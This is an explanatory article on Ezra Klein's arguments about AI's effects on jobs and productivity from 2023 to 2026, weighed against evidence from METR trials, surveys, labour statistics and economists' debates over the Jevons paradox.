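# Ezra Klein on AI, jobs and the economy

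## Who Ezra Klein is and what he has said about AI and work

Ezra Klein is an American policy journalist who writes a column for The New York Times and hosts its podcast The Ezra Klein Show. Since 2023 he has argued in both about what artificial intelligence (AI) will do to jobs and economic growth. In that time, the technology has gone from chatbots that answer questions to systems that write most of a company's software. Klein's degree is in political science, and when he talks about the labor market he mostly weighs what economists and people in the AI industry have told him.

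Klein started as a blogger in the mid-2000s. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit whose podcast interviewed him in 2023, he was then hired by The American Prospect, a liberal magazine, and later by The Washington Post. At the Post he ran Wonkblog, which covered domestic policy. He co-founded Vox, a site that explains the news, in 2014 and moved to The New York Times in 2020. Those years left him thinking that government moves slowly, and he told 80,000 Hours that "policy does not stay ahead of exponential progress curves."

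In *Abundance* (2025), Klein and the journalist Derek Thompson argue that well-meant rules have made it too slow and expensive to build housing, clean energy and railways, especially in places that Democrats govern. The book was a bestseller, and leading Democrats now seek Klein's advice, according to the host of the AI podcast The Last Invention, who interviewed him in *Ezra Klein on the Uncertain Politics of A.I* (2025). Klein also tends to look for bottlenecks when he thinks about AI. When the economist Tyler Cowen asked him about AI in government, in Conversations with Tyler's *Ezra Klein on the Abundance Agenda* (2025), Klein turned to drug development. He said that if AI produces far more promising drugs, someone still has to find the animals and human volunteers to test them on.

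Klein set out his current position in May 2026, in *Why the AI job apocalypse (probably) won’t happen*. He thinks mass unemployment is unlikely, though he does not rule it out. He thinks AI is more likely to take some jobs and leave most of them. In his view, the United States is least prepared for this outcome, because Americans mobilize for an emergency but tend to blame individual workers when the problem is smaller.

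### The main statements, by date

- April 2023: In The Ezra Klein Show's *Why A.I. Might Not Take Your Job or Supercharge the Economy* (2023), Klein took listeners' questions and explained why he doubted that AI would send productivity soaring.
- May 2023: In a Times column that Jordan News reprinted as *Beyond the ‘Matrix’ theory of the human mind*, he warned that AI might distract office workers and cut out the slow reading and drafting that give them ideas.
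- March 2025: He interviewed Ben Buchanan, who had advised the Biden White House on AI, about the approach of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do almost any cognitive task a human can do.
- March 2025: When Cowen suggested to him on Conversations with Tyler that the federal government should prepare for AGI by laying people off, Klein replied that it should first decide what it wants the AI to do.
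- December 2025: He told The Last Invention that some job loss is coming and that AI is "a technology of substitution."
- February 2026: Interviewing Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, in The Ezra Klein Show's *How Fast Will A.I. Agents Rip Through the Economy?* (2026), he declared that AI able to do useful work on its own had arrived, and pressed Clark on what it would do to entry-level jobs.
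- May 2026: In his column on the "job apocalypse," Klein sided with the economists who doubt that mass joblessness is coming and warned about smaller, scattered losses.

### Telling his claims from his questions

Klein's columns are stronger evidence of his views than much of what he says on his podcast. He told The Last Invention that he tries to understand the world through reporting, reading and interviews, and then makes arguments from what he has learned. The columns are those arguments, in words he chose and had time to reconsider. Much of the podcast is part of the earlier effort to understand, and he may ask a question only to test what the guest thinks.

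The Clark interview has examples of both. Klein asked Clark to bet on whether unemployment among college graduates would be higher in three years, and Clark guessed that it would be, "but not by much." That forecast is Clark's. Klein also put to him a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs, and asked whether he agreed. Repeating the prediction did not commit Klein to it. (Speaking aloud, he gave the time frame as "the next couple of years"; in Klein's May column it is five years, which is one reason to prefer the written version where there is one.)

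Klein opens episodes with a monologue in which he speaks for himself, and he used one to announce the arrival of AI that can work unaided. He also makes arguments in some of his questions. Late in his conversation with Clark on The Ezra Klein Show, he said that a sudden collapse in employment worried him less than a rise of 175 or 300 percent in the unemployment rate of marketing graduates, since people could still tell those graduates that they should have worked harder. He called this uneven kind of loss more likely before asking for Clark's view. Less than three months later, he asserted the same idea in his column, adding truckers to the marketers, so it can safely be treated as his own view.

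Klein's views can be misread even when he is the guest, because hosts often ask hypothetical questions. Cowen asked whether he could support a version of USAID, the American foreign aid agency, with 350 employees plus AGI. Klein said he could imagine it, but then pointed out that the AGI contributed nothing in the example, which depended entirely on a clear idea of what foreign aid is for. A reader who saw only his first answer would think he supported replacing civil servants with machines.

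Klein also interviews guests whose views he may not share. In October 2026 he talked with Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who holds that AI is similar enough to earlier revolutionary technologies for their history to be a guide. The description of the episode, *Intelligence Isn't Power* (The Ezra Klein Show, 2026), presents this as Narayanan's case, which Klein wanted to hear.

The date of a statement also matters, because the systems Klein was describing changed. In the "Matrix" column he limited his remarks to the systems then in use, naming OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Bard, and wrote that they mostly summarized what they had seen and produced text resembling it. By February 2026 he was discussing software that plans and carries out tasks. Some of his doubts from 2023 may well apply to the newer systems, but that has to be argued, and he has continued to argue it.

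### What the terms mean

The meaning of AGI varies widely in this debate. The Ringer's *How Superintelligent AI Could Upend Work and Politics* (2025), the notes to an episode of Thompson's own podcast, defines it as AI that can do nearly all valuable cognitive work at least as well as humans. That definition leaves out physical work, such as the hands-on parts of plumbing and nursing. Klein's argument about jobs does not depend on AGI arriving by a particular date. He told The Last Invention that he did not know whether a superintelligence would emerge, and that he did not believe a system would improve itself beyond human control overnight. He was sure only that AI was already changing society and would continue to advance.

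An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out tasks over time, without a human prompting each step. Unlike a chatbot, which waits for the next message, an agent takes an instruction, runs programs or searches files, detects when something has failed and tries another way. Clark gave The Ezra Klein Show an example from his spare time. He asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to rebuild a small simulation of predators and prey that he had once written. In about ten minutes it produced a better version, along with the supporting software and graphics. Clark estimated that a skilled programmer would have needed several hours or even days. The result depended heavily on the instructions. A first attempt, from one sloppy paragraph, was full of bugs, and the good version came only after Clark had Claude interview him and turn his answers into a detailed specification.

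In the column that Jordan News reprinted, Klein describes productivity growth as the extra output a country gets without adding workers, factories or land. If a bakery with the same staff and ovens goes from 100 loaves a day to 102, its productivity has grown by 2 percent. That figure doesn't show who keeps the gain or whether employment changes, since the bakery could sell the extra loaves or bake the old number with fewer people.

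Displacement is the loss of a job, or of demand for an occupation, because a machine does the work. If a firm stops hiring junior analysts because a machine does their work, there are fewer openings for people who want to become analysts, even though nobody has been laid off. Clark expected the effect on young graduates to appear as fewer openings, so a count of layoffs could miss much of it.

### Why a machine can take over a task and leave the job

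A job is a bundle of tasks. An accountant adds up columns of figures, but also decides which figures belong there, explains them to a client and answers for them if they are wrong. Platformer's *An economist's case against the AI jobs-pocalypse* notes James Manyika of Google's point that a task is much easier to automate than a job. Most of the disagreement about AI and employment is about what happens to the remaining tasks when some are automated.

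If an office has 100 analysts who each spend 40 percent of their time summarizing documents, and an AI system takes over all of the summarizing at negligible cost, 60 analysts can do what 100 did before. If clients want no more analysis than they used to, 40 people are surplus. If lower prices lead clients to order two-thirds more, the office needs all 100 again, and if orders double, it needs 120. The effect on employment therefore depends both on how much of a job a machine can do and on how much more of the work people will buy once it gets cheaper.

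Klein's favorite example is the spreadsheet. VisiCalc, the first electronic one, went on sale in 1979 and did in minutes what had taken teams of accountants days. People predicted mass unemployment for bookkeepers, but Klein writes that the number of accountants quadrupled over the next 40 years. The example is a good illustration of a profession growing while one of its tasks disappears, but it fits less closely than he suggests, because the prediction was about bookkeepers and the figure is for accountants. Growth in the better-paid occupation does not show that bookkeepers did well.

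In February 2026 Clark told The Ezra Klein Show that Claude was writing "comfortably the majority" of Anthropic's code, and he agreed with Klein that more people with software engineering skills worked there than two years earlier. When Klein asked what they did, Clark said that some built tools to monitor the AI agents and others had worked on a delay the agents had caused. People and other software have to check new code before it can join the main body of a program, and once there was far more code, the checks held everything up until Anthropic rebuilt the process. Clark connected this with the economic idea of O-ring automation, in which the slowest task in a process limits the output of the whole process. As machines speed up some tasks, people move to the slow ones and improve them, sometimes to the point where a machine can take those over too and the people move to other tasks.

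How far this applies to other employers is uncertain. Anthropic sells one of the products most in demand anywhere, so it has plenty of reason to hire regardless of what its software can do. An insurer with flat sales has less reason to hire. Clark also said that experienced engineers had become more valuable to the company, while the value of junior ones was "a bit more dubious." Junior jobs contain more of the basic tasks that Claude can already do.

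Economists call a machine a substitute for labor when it does what the worker did, and a complement when it makes the worker's remaining effort more valuable. One system can be both in the same job. Klein stressed substitution when he spoke to The Last Invention, saying that AI learns from human work and imitates it, and that employers want it because human workers are expensive and have complaints. In the May column he gave more attention to AI as a complement, but allowed that it might turn out to be a substitute where earlier tools were not.

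As machines improve, automating tasks also comes closer to eliminating jobs. In the office of 100 analysts, a system that could do 95 percent of the work would leave enough for five people, and orders would have to grow twentyfold to keep everyone employed. AGI, by definition, would come close to doing that much of any desk job. People would then be left mainly with work that customers want a human to do, however well a machine can do it.

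## Why he doubts that AI will make workers more productive

Klein made his main argument about productivity in his May 2023 New York Times column, *Beyond the ‘Matrix’ Theory of the Mind*. He draws mostly on the example of the internet. He asks readers to imagine being promised in 1970 a tool that would hold nearly everything humanity knew, translate text instantly and let almost anyone work with anyone else. They would have expected economies to grow much faster, but productivity, he writes, now grows at about half the rate of the 1950s and '60s.

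Klein thinks the internet could have raised productivity in two ways. It could help people do their existing work faster, and he credits it with a bump in productivity growth from about 1995 to 2005, when companies digitized their operations. It could also make people smarter by connecting them to each other and to information. Klein considers this the greater promise, but believes distraction cancelled out much of the benefit. He doubts he wrote the column any faster than he would have in 1970, because he had to work so hard to hold a train of thought.

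His evidence comes from Gloria Mark, a professor of information science at the University of California, Irvine. In 2004 she found that people spent an average of 2.5 minutes on one screen. By 2012 the average time on a single task was 75 seconds, and by the time of the column it was about 47 seconds. Mark compares the mind to a whiteboard that a person has to wipe and refill at every switch, with traces of the old task left behind. Klein infers that this switching helped slow productivity growth. Mark's figures show that people switch far more often, but they don't measure how much less people produced, and growth could have slowed after 2005 for other reasons.

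He thought AI's enthusiasts were repeating a mistake people had made with the internet. In his view, they counted the gains from faster coders and customer service agents but left out the costs: errors, a flood of text, and the loss of what people learn by reading and drafting for themselves.

### Errors where accuracy matters

Language models sometimes make things up, so someone has to check what they produce. Klein expected this need for checking to hold AI back in the work that matters most for growth, such as medicine, much as driverless cars had spread slowly because pretty good driving was not good enough. He expected AI to spread fastest where mistakes matter little. The technology site CNET had AI write articles for human editors to check, and 41 of the 77 contained errors that the editors missed. CNET paused the program. BuzzFeed kept using AI for quizzes and travel guides, though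 many were shoddy, because accuracy matters less in a quiz.

Of Klein's three worries, this one has weakened most as the models have improved. In a survey by the research group Epoch AI, workers kept about two-thirds of AI outputs with minor edits at most, revised another 27 percent more heavily and largely redid 5 percent. Light editing doesn't prove that the work was good, since CNET's editors let errors through too. AI use has also spread widely. *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research paper, reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Sixty-nine percent of the businesses used AI, although the executives themselves averaged only about an hour and a half a week with it. Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco Fed, a regional arm of the US central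 bank, reported in February 2026 that even in health care, firms are automating routine tasks.

Companies can also limit AI to the cases that suit it. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes a trial that the Chinese online retailer Alibaba ran in August 2024, with 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats. Some of the workers supervised an AI agent on the chats that qualified for it and handled the rest themselves, while the others handled every chat themselves. Alibaba extended the system to all its workers the day after the trial ended, which was too soon for the decision to count as a judgment of the results.

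The best controlled evidence of a change in productivity comes from programming. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, asked experienced developers to list tasks from their own projects, then randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. The first trial covered 16 developers and 246 tasks in early 2025. AI made the tasks take 19 percent longer, according to the abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*.

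METR (2026) began a second trial that August, with newer tools and more than 800 tasks. With AI, the ten developers who returned from the first trial took about 18 percent less time, and the 47 new recruits took about 4 percent less. Neither figure is precise enough to rule out a small slowdown. METR thinks the true gain is probably larger, because some developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of participants held back tasks they did not want to do by hand. One admitted to avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

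AI still makes mistakes. In EconoFact's podcast episode *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (July 2026), the host asked the economist Jed Kolko about legal briefs that cite invented cases. Kolko expected AI to improve in most respects, if not all. Checking its work still takes time, but this no longer stops most firms from using it.

### More text than anyone can read

A language model can write a document of almost any length with little effort from the user, but somebody then has to deal with it. Klein compares this to email and Slack, the office messaging service. Both let people communicate faster, but he thinks the burden of the extra messages outweighed the gain. In one of his examples, taken from The Economist, residents who oppose a new development use GPT-4 to produce a 1,000-page complaint, which someone then has to answer.

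The official who receives it could ask AI for a summary. Jonathan Frankle, then chief scientist of the AI company MosaicML, described to Klein a possible outcome in which one person uses ChatGPT to turn a few points into a long email and the recipient uses it to turn the email back into a few points. Frankle called this the "boring apocalypse."

Some experimental evidence supports the idea that people write more, and worse, when a machine will read it. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) gave people a real work task online and told some of them that AI would judge the result. Those people produced more than people who expected a human judge, but the quality was lower for a given amount of output.

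But AI text doesn't always make more work for the person who receives it. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, human agents with an AI assistant replied faster and wrote a larger share of the messages, and customers wrote less.

Overload seems to be a bigger problem for heavy AI users. Fortune reported on a Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 full-time US workers. Those who used up to three AI tools said they had become more productive, but self-reported productivity dropped sharply among those who used four or more, and workers complained of brain fog and small mistakes. People who use four or more tools may have more hectic jobs, so the survey can't show that the tools caused these problems. *AI Doesn't Reduce Work, It Intensifies It* (Harvard Business Review, 2026) describes an eight-month study that found a surge in productivity together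 with mental fatigue and unsustainable hours. That fits Klein's comparison with Slack fairly well, except that he expected the drawbacks to outweigh the gains.

Readers can probably keep up with some kinds of text better than others. Anthropic rebuilt its checks to keep up with Claude's code, and software can do much of that checking. A planning office has no comparable software test for a 1,000-page complaint. If a summary of the complaint leaves out a valid objection, the office may not find out until someone sues.

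### What people learn by doing the reading

Klein thinks many people wrongly imagine that gaining knowledge works as it does in the film *The Matrix*, where characters download skills such as kung fu straight into their heads. In his view, someone who spends nine hours with a biography connects it to what they already know and has thoughts they wouldn't otherwise have had. Someone who reads a summary gets the facts without doing that thinking. He told New York Times readers that this is why he reads 100-page Supreme Court documents and writes his own "crummy first drafts." He grants that many office tasks are dull enough to automate.

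Klein raised this worry with Jack Clark of Anthropic on The Ezra Klein Show in February 2026. Clark had described a colleague who decides in the morning what research he wants, sets five copies of Claude to work on it and goes for a run. When he gets back, he looks at the results, asks two more copies to study them and goes for a walk. Clark said that people who worked this way were much more effective. Klein questioned this. He said that being handed eight research reports after a morning run feels productive, but that doing the research would have been the productive thing. His own producers could read everything before an interview and write him a report, but he finds that this doesn't work unless he does the reading too. He feared that people would become the bottleneck, spending their days absorbing "B level reports."

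Clark replied that most people can do only two to four hours of truly creative work a day. The rest is what he called "schlep," and he now gives much of that to AI. For example, he had Claude go through his calendar and make sure every meeting had a document for notes. Where he was meeting someone for the first time, Claude created the document and asked him five questions about what he wanted to cover. He said nobody learns anything from doing that by hand. But he conceded much of Klein's point. He warned that some people could slip into a "junk food work experience," in which they look productive and learn nothing, and he agreed that good taste comes from reading primary sources and doing some of the work oneself.

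The calendar example is good, but it doesn't answer Klein's question, which was about research. In Clark's story about the morning run, the colleague delegated research, and Clark offered no measure of whether that colleague's work had improved.

Klein had not changed his mind by May 2026. In his column on jobs, he wrote that reading one difficult book slowly is far better than absorbing summaries of 12, and that struggling through a first draft brings more new ideas than editing five AI drafts. He knew people with "small armies of AI agents" and wrote that he had not noticed their work improving, and that in some cases it had clearly declined. This is his impression of people he knows, without a comparison group. The same column also gives a counterexample, in which AI helped Klein validate a research idea and so gave him a new question to explore with his editor.

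Experiments haven't settled whether relying on AI wears skills away. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Gálvez and Lombardi (2026) gave 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 a business problem to solve, some with an AI assistant and some without, and then a further exercise that everyone did without AI. The assistant improved everyone's performance on the business problem, and helped people with less education most. But Gálvez and Lombardi concluded that differences in people's underlying skills still affected how well they did unaided, so AI narrowed the gap in what people could produce more than the gap in what they could do alone. It's hard to tell from one session what years of relying on AI would do to those skills.

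Alibaba's best customer service agents come closer to what Klein describes. They worked faster with the AI assistant, but *Generative AI in Action* reports that the quality of their service fell, both in customers' ratings and in an objective measure based on customers having to try again. As the best agents, they had the most skill to lose, but the assistant may just have given them worse answers than their own. Answering customers is also very different from writing a column, and neither experiment measured new ideas, which Klein cares about most.

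### Feeling faster

In the May column, Klein advised readers to mistrust the feeling of efficiency, and the evidence firmly supports him. Before METR's first trial, the developers expected AI to cut the time they spent on tasks by 24 percent. Afterward they believed it had cut that time by 20 percent, but it had actually increased it by 19 percent.

The same doubt applies to newer and larger claims. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the medians for how much more valuable their work had become ranged from only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR asked. METR suspects that when AI makes a task quick, people do more such tasks even if they matter little. For example, a researcher might build an interactive data dashboard that would once have taken far too long, even if the project hardly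 needs it.

Even the lower numbers may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed gains of ten times or more on at least two of its questions. It could inspect the finished work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. The sample is also unrepresentative, since only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied.

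METR (2026) instead analyzed records of seven staff members' work with Claude Code and estimated that they finished the recorded tasks 1.5 to 13 times faster. The author thought the true productivity gain was substantially lower, because someone who saves 90 percent of the time on some tasks does not produce ten times as much value. So people can save time and still overestimate how much more they have achieved.

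### The national figures

In the executive survey that NBER summarized, 89 percent said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity over the past three years. The researchers estimated the average gain at 0.29 percent, and respondents expected a gain of 1.4 percent over the next three years. The executives answered before most firms had any experience with the AI agents of 2026, so the survey is better evidence about chatbots than about agents.

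US productivity has nevertheless picked up. Nida Çakır Melek and Sydney Miller of the Kansas City Fed found that output per hour grew by about 2.5 percent a year from late 2022 to mid-2025, compared with 1.2 percent in the 2010s. Industries that used more AI tended to have faster productivity growth, but AI use explained very little about which industries drove the national pickup. Manufacturing contributed more than the information industry, despite using less AI. Industries that make up about 64 percent of the economy contributed nothing to the pickup on balance.

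The best reply to Klein is that this is what the early years of a major technology look like. Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, describes the path as a J-curve. Firms first spend heavily on new tools, training and reorganization but get little extra output. Productivity takes off later, once the new ways of working produce results. Brynjolfsson calculated that US productivity grew by about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double the 1.4 percent average of the past decade, and declared that a "harvest phase" was beginning, as Ma (2026) reported in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*. He added that it would take several more periods of strong growth to confirm the trend. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, was not persuaded and said that AI was everywhere except in the incoming economic data.

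Klein's own comparison with the internet partly supports Brynjolfsson. In the San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026), Hamza Abdelrahman and Andrew Foerster estimated the chance that the United States had entered a lasting period of fast productivity growth. For the end of 2025, they put it at 57 percent based on output per hour, but only 21 percent based on total factor productivity, which also takes account of workers' equipment and software. The gap suggests that workers are producing more largely because firms have bought them more tools. But the results were similarly mixed when the economists reran their model with data that stopped in 1997, so a skeptic at the time could have missed the internet boom that was already under way.

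A delay in the gains would not fully answer Klein's argument, though. Kolko told EconoFact that the big effects may come only after firms redesign how they operate, which can take years. Klein ended the "Matrix" column by calling for a similar redesign, with offices and workflows built so that AI deepens people's thinking instead of distracting them. He and the optimists disagree mainly about whether firms will do it well. He argues that firms had the same chance with the internet and ended up with distracting tools like Slack.

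The latest figures don't yet show a takeoff. Output per hour rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), but single quarters jump around. Over the full year the gain was 2.1 percent, as the title of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* announces. That is about the average for the current business cycle, which began in late 2019, three years before ChatGPT. (The comparison is a little harsh, since the year started from an unusually strong quarter.)

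Klein never ruled out another bump in productivity growth like the one from 1995 to 2005, but he doubts the larger promise of a return to something like the growth of the 1950s and '60s. If that growth was about twice the recent average, as he says, a return to it would mean roughly 2.8 percent a year. Brynjolfsson's figure for 2025 comes very close to that, but growth over the latest 12 months falls well short.

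## Whether AI will replace office workers, and how soon

Between 2023 and 2026, Klein changed his mind about how fast AI would improve, but much less about whether it would put most people out of work. He had separated the two questions years earlier, in a post he wrote while at Vox about why he didn't expect AI to take everyone's job, which the Niskanen Center quoted in a reply. He argued that when technology takes over the most necessary work, people invent less necessary work and come to value it. Even an AI with human-level intelligence would lack human-level "sociability, or appearance, or personality." He added that yoga tapes hadn't replaced instructors and seemed, if anything, to have increased demand for them.

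### How his expectations changed

In 2023 Klein called much of what language models wrote "surprisingly hollow" on his podcast, The Ezra Klein Show. He compared it to bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning content with no real relationship to the truth. But that April he also told listeners that he saw AI less as a normal technology than as a "hyper object," a term for something too vast to take in whole.

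By March 2025, when he interviewed Buchanan, Klein was saying that perhaps the most transformative technology in human history was "landing in a two- to three-year time frame." The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quoted this beside Klein's remarks from 2023 in *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI* and wrote that he missed "the old Ezra."

In February 2026 Klein opened his interview with Clark on The Ezra Klein Show by saying that the time of always talking about the future was over. He said models that could program on their own, faster and better than most coders, "are here now." An index of software company shares had fallen 20 percent. Excellent engineers he had known for years, who were skeptical of AI hype, were emailing him to say they didn't see how their jobs could exist in a year or two.

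Klein retracted none of this in May, when he wrote that mass unemployment was still unlikely. He pointed out that the unemployment rate was 4.3 percent in March 2026, compared with 4.4 percent in March 2020, and that demand for software engineers was booming. Companies such as Block and Meta had named AI as the reason for job cuts, but Klein suspected that they might be reversing earlier overhiring and giving investors the explanation they would like best. His main reason, close to the one he gave at Vox, was that a machine's ability to do a task doesn't determine what people will want to buy, or from whom.

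### Marcus's objection to the 2025 timeline

Marcus put the chance of AGI arriving within two to three years at "almost zero." He listed four abilities that AGI would need and language models lacked: applying an abstract rule to unfamiliar cases, reasoning reliably over abstractions, keeping track of individuals and their properties without making things up, and understanding complex sentences. As an example of the first, he cited a test in which OpenAI's o1-mini failed to multiply numbers of around 20 digits, which a good calculator always gets right. He had published the same list in 2001. Nobody had found a principled solution to any of these problems since, so he thought it very unlikely that anyone would solve all four at once.

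He also complained that Klein gave hardly any reasons for his timeline, apart from a good experience with Deep Research, a tool that writes research reports, and the word of people in industry and government. He wrote that AI companies have an interest in making people believe AGI is close, because that belief justifies the companies' valuations.

Klein replied by email, but on a narrower point. Marcus had praised Buchanan for urging "intellectual humility," which Marcus took as gentle pushback against Klein's certainty about when AGI would arrive. Klein suggested that Buchanan had meant uncertainty about what the government should do, more than about AGI's timing. Marcus added the correction to his post and said Klein might well be right. By Marcus's account, Klein neither defended nor withdrew his timeline in the email.

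Klein's two to three years end between March 2027 and March 2028, so it's too early for a final verdict, but "almost zero" already looks much too low. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) describes an OpenAI test built from real professional tasks that take an average of seven hours. On 220 of these tasks, expert judges rated the work of GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, as good as or better than a human professional's 83 percent of the time. Newer models have come out since.

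In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Jason Furman (2026) thinks AI, directed by senior economists, could do 95 percent of his first job, as a junior staffer at the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Clinton. He later chaired the council under President Obama. Furman has also built a system that writes economics papers from brief instructions, taking two to ten hours on each. He considers complaints about hallucination barely relevant to current AI agents.

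Developers got there partly by working around the problems on Marcus's list. Clark told The Ezra Klein Show that newer systems train on solving problems with tools, including calculators and spreadsheets, and that the main advance was getting them to detect their own mistakes and try another approach. An agent that multiplies two long numbers by running a program hasn't learned multiplication in the sense Marcus wants, but a correct answer is enough for an employer.

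The work Furman would still leave to people mostly involves dealing with others, such as briefing the president, testifying to Congress and arguing with economists outside the building. Klein expects much of the future demand for labor to come from work like this.

### What people will still want from people

Klein takes this part of his argument from Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago. Imas argues in *What will be scarce?* that any forecast about advanced AI should begin by asking what will become scarce. In 1900 about 40 percent of American workers farmed, and now fewer than 2 percent do. Food became cheap, but people can eat only so much, so they spent the savings on other things and workers moved into factories and then services. Imas expects AI to make anything a machine can produce cheap in the same way. Spending would then shift toward what he calls the relational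 sector, which is work that people value partly because of the person doing it, such as teaching, nursing, therapy and hospitality.

Evidence from spending patterns and from an experiment supports him. Economists who studied earlier shifts of this kind attributed more than three-quarters of the change to rising incomes and only about a quarter to changes in relative prices. In 2022 the top fifth of American households spent about 4.3 times as much as the bottom fifth overall, but the ratio was much larger for in-person dining, entertainment and education. In the experiment, Imas and a colleague had people bid for art prints. Being the only copy added 44 percent to the value of a human-made print, but only 21 percent to one made with AI.

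Klein writes that the relational sector "will explode," which is a bolder claim than Imas's essay makes. Imas predicts that the sector's share of the economy will grow, but he thinks the share of income going to workers as a whole may well shrink. He limits his argument to rich countries. The argument also depends on ordinary people having money to spend, and Imas has described how demand could collapse if wages did.

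A reply posted under the essay, evidently by Philip Trammell, whose work Imas discusses there, raises a harder problem. The rich have spent more than the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages, and people today are hundreds of times richer than they were then. Yet the share of spending on human performers is close to zero, because people kept inventing other things to buy. If AI speeds up invention, it could keep drawing money away from human services even as everyone gets richer. Imas's best answer is that performers are a small part of the relational sector, which by his definition already employs nearly 50 million Americans, many of them in schools and health care.

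That makes it plausible that there will be plenty of work in 20 years, but an analyst who loses her job next year may not want to become a nurse or be able to do so quickly.

### The spreadsheet and the accountants

Klein also thinks many office workers may not need to move at all. He cites the Jevons paradox, which the British economist William Stanley Jevons described in 1865. Using a resource more efficiently can raise total use of it, because it becomes cheaper. In Klein's telling, James Watt's steam engine got more than twice as much power from a given amount of coal, and Britain's demand for coal tripled. The same could happen with office labor. If AI lets one accountant do the work of two, clients might want so much more accounting that firms hire more accountants.

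The spreadsheet is supposed to be an example of this. Klein's figure comes from Eldar Maksymov, an accounting professor at Arizona State University, who writes in *The Jevons Paradox and Insatiable Humans* (2026) that the number of US accountants quadrupled between 1980 and 2022, growing nearly seven times as fast as the population. He calls this the "cleanest modern test" of the paradox.

Government figures don't show that the number of accountants quadrupled. *Occupational winners and losers* (Leon, 1982) gives 1,047,000 accountants in 1980, so a quadrupling would have produced about 4.2 million. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Accountants and Auditors* page gives 1,579,800 jobs in 2024, an increase of about 50 percent, roughly in line with population growth. The two counts come from different surveys, but the surveys hardly differ by enough to explain a gap of 2.6 million. The profession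 had also grown by 47 percent between 1972 and 1980, almost entirely before VisiCalc went on sale, so growth slowed in the spreadsheet era.

Bookkeepers, the group whose jobs people had feared for, did worse. Leon counted 1,904,000 of them in 1980. By 2025, bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks held about 1.5 million jobs, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The two groups together had about 3 million people in 1980 and have 3.1 million now, in a much larger economy.

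The example supports Klein's conclusion that a tool can take over a large part of an occupation's work without causing mass unemployment, but not the claim that cheaper accounting led to a boom in hiring accountants. The economists David Autor and Neil Thompson, whose work Imas summarizes, have an explanation that fits better. When a machine takes the simpler tasks in an occupation, as accounting software did for bookkeeping clerks, the remaining work becomes more specialized and better paid, and fewer people qualify for it. When it takes the harder tasks, more people can do the job, so employment rises and wages fall.

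### When cheaper work creates jobs

Whether the Jevons paradox protects an occupation depends on how strongly customers respond to a lower price. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, written here as *e*. The following illustration is not Klein's.

Suppose AI halves the labor needed for each report a consulting firm sells, and the price also halves. If the price elasticity of demand is a constant *e*, customers buy 2^*e* times as many reports. Each report takes half the labor, so employment changes by a factor of 2^*e* × ½, or 2^(*e*−1), and grows only if *e* is greater than 1. Employment falls by about 29% when *e* is 0.5, stays the same when *e* is 1, and doubles when *e* is 2.

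However, the price may fall by less than the labor does. If wages make up half the price of a report and the firm's other costs stay the same, halving the labor per report cuts the price by only a quarter. The table shows how many workers a firm that started with 100 would need in each case.

| Elasticity (*e*) | Workers needed if the price halves | Workers needed if the price falls by a quarter |
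|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71 | 58 |
| 1 | 100 | 67 |
| 2 | 200 | 89 |

In the right-hand column, *e* would have to be about 2.4 to keep all 100 people employed. A firm that keeps the savings as profit instead of lowering its price creates no extra demand this way.

History has examples of both outcomes. The Conversable Economist (2026) notes that the United States had 350,000 telephone switchboard operators in 1950 and that the job then disappeared. People made far more calls as calling got easier, but the extra calls didn't need operators. Tawil gives the example of four cashiers replaced by four checkout kiosks and one employee who watches over them. Cheaper checkout doesn't make people check out more often.

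Torsten Slok of Apollo thinks office work is more like coal, and that demand is already rising for cheaper legal, consulting and financial services. Fortune (2026) objected that the Jevons paradox applies when a cheaper input opens up uses that didn't exist before, as the steam engine did. Some of Slok's examples probably meet that condition, since many people who could use a lawyer can't afford one, but demand for quarterly compliance reports seems less likely to grow by a third.

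Klein finds that using AI makes him want more from people. After it flagged his symptoms as concerning, he saw a doctor, who told him he had allergies. When it gave him an insight about a personal problem, he took the insight to his therapist. It made captioning videos easy, and he now works with more video editors. Something similar happened before AI, when he went from being his podcast's only researcher to having a team. He then prepared for longer and took on harder episodes.

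These are good examples of how demand can grow, but Klein is an unusual customer. He can pay for a therapist, and his show is successful enough to hire people. Most of the people he turned to are also established professionals whose judgment he trusts, while the AI did first-pass research that an assistant might once have done.

### What the 2026 figures show

There is no sign of mass unemployment so far. The unemployment rate was 4.0 percent in November 2026, lower than when Klein wrote his column. But Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, attributes the latest fall to people leaving the labor market. People who have stopped looking for work don't count as unemployed, and the labor force shrank by about 178,000 in November and by a million over the year. Employers cut 6,000 jobs, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to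 PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Hourly wages rose by 3 percent over the year, less than inflation. One economist Rainey quotes still called the report "awesomely strong", arguing that most people who want a job already have one.

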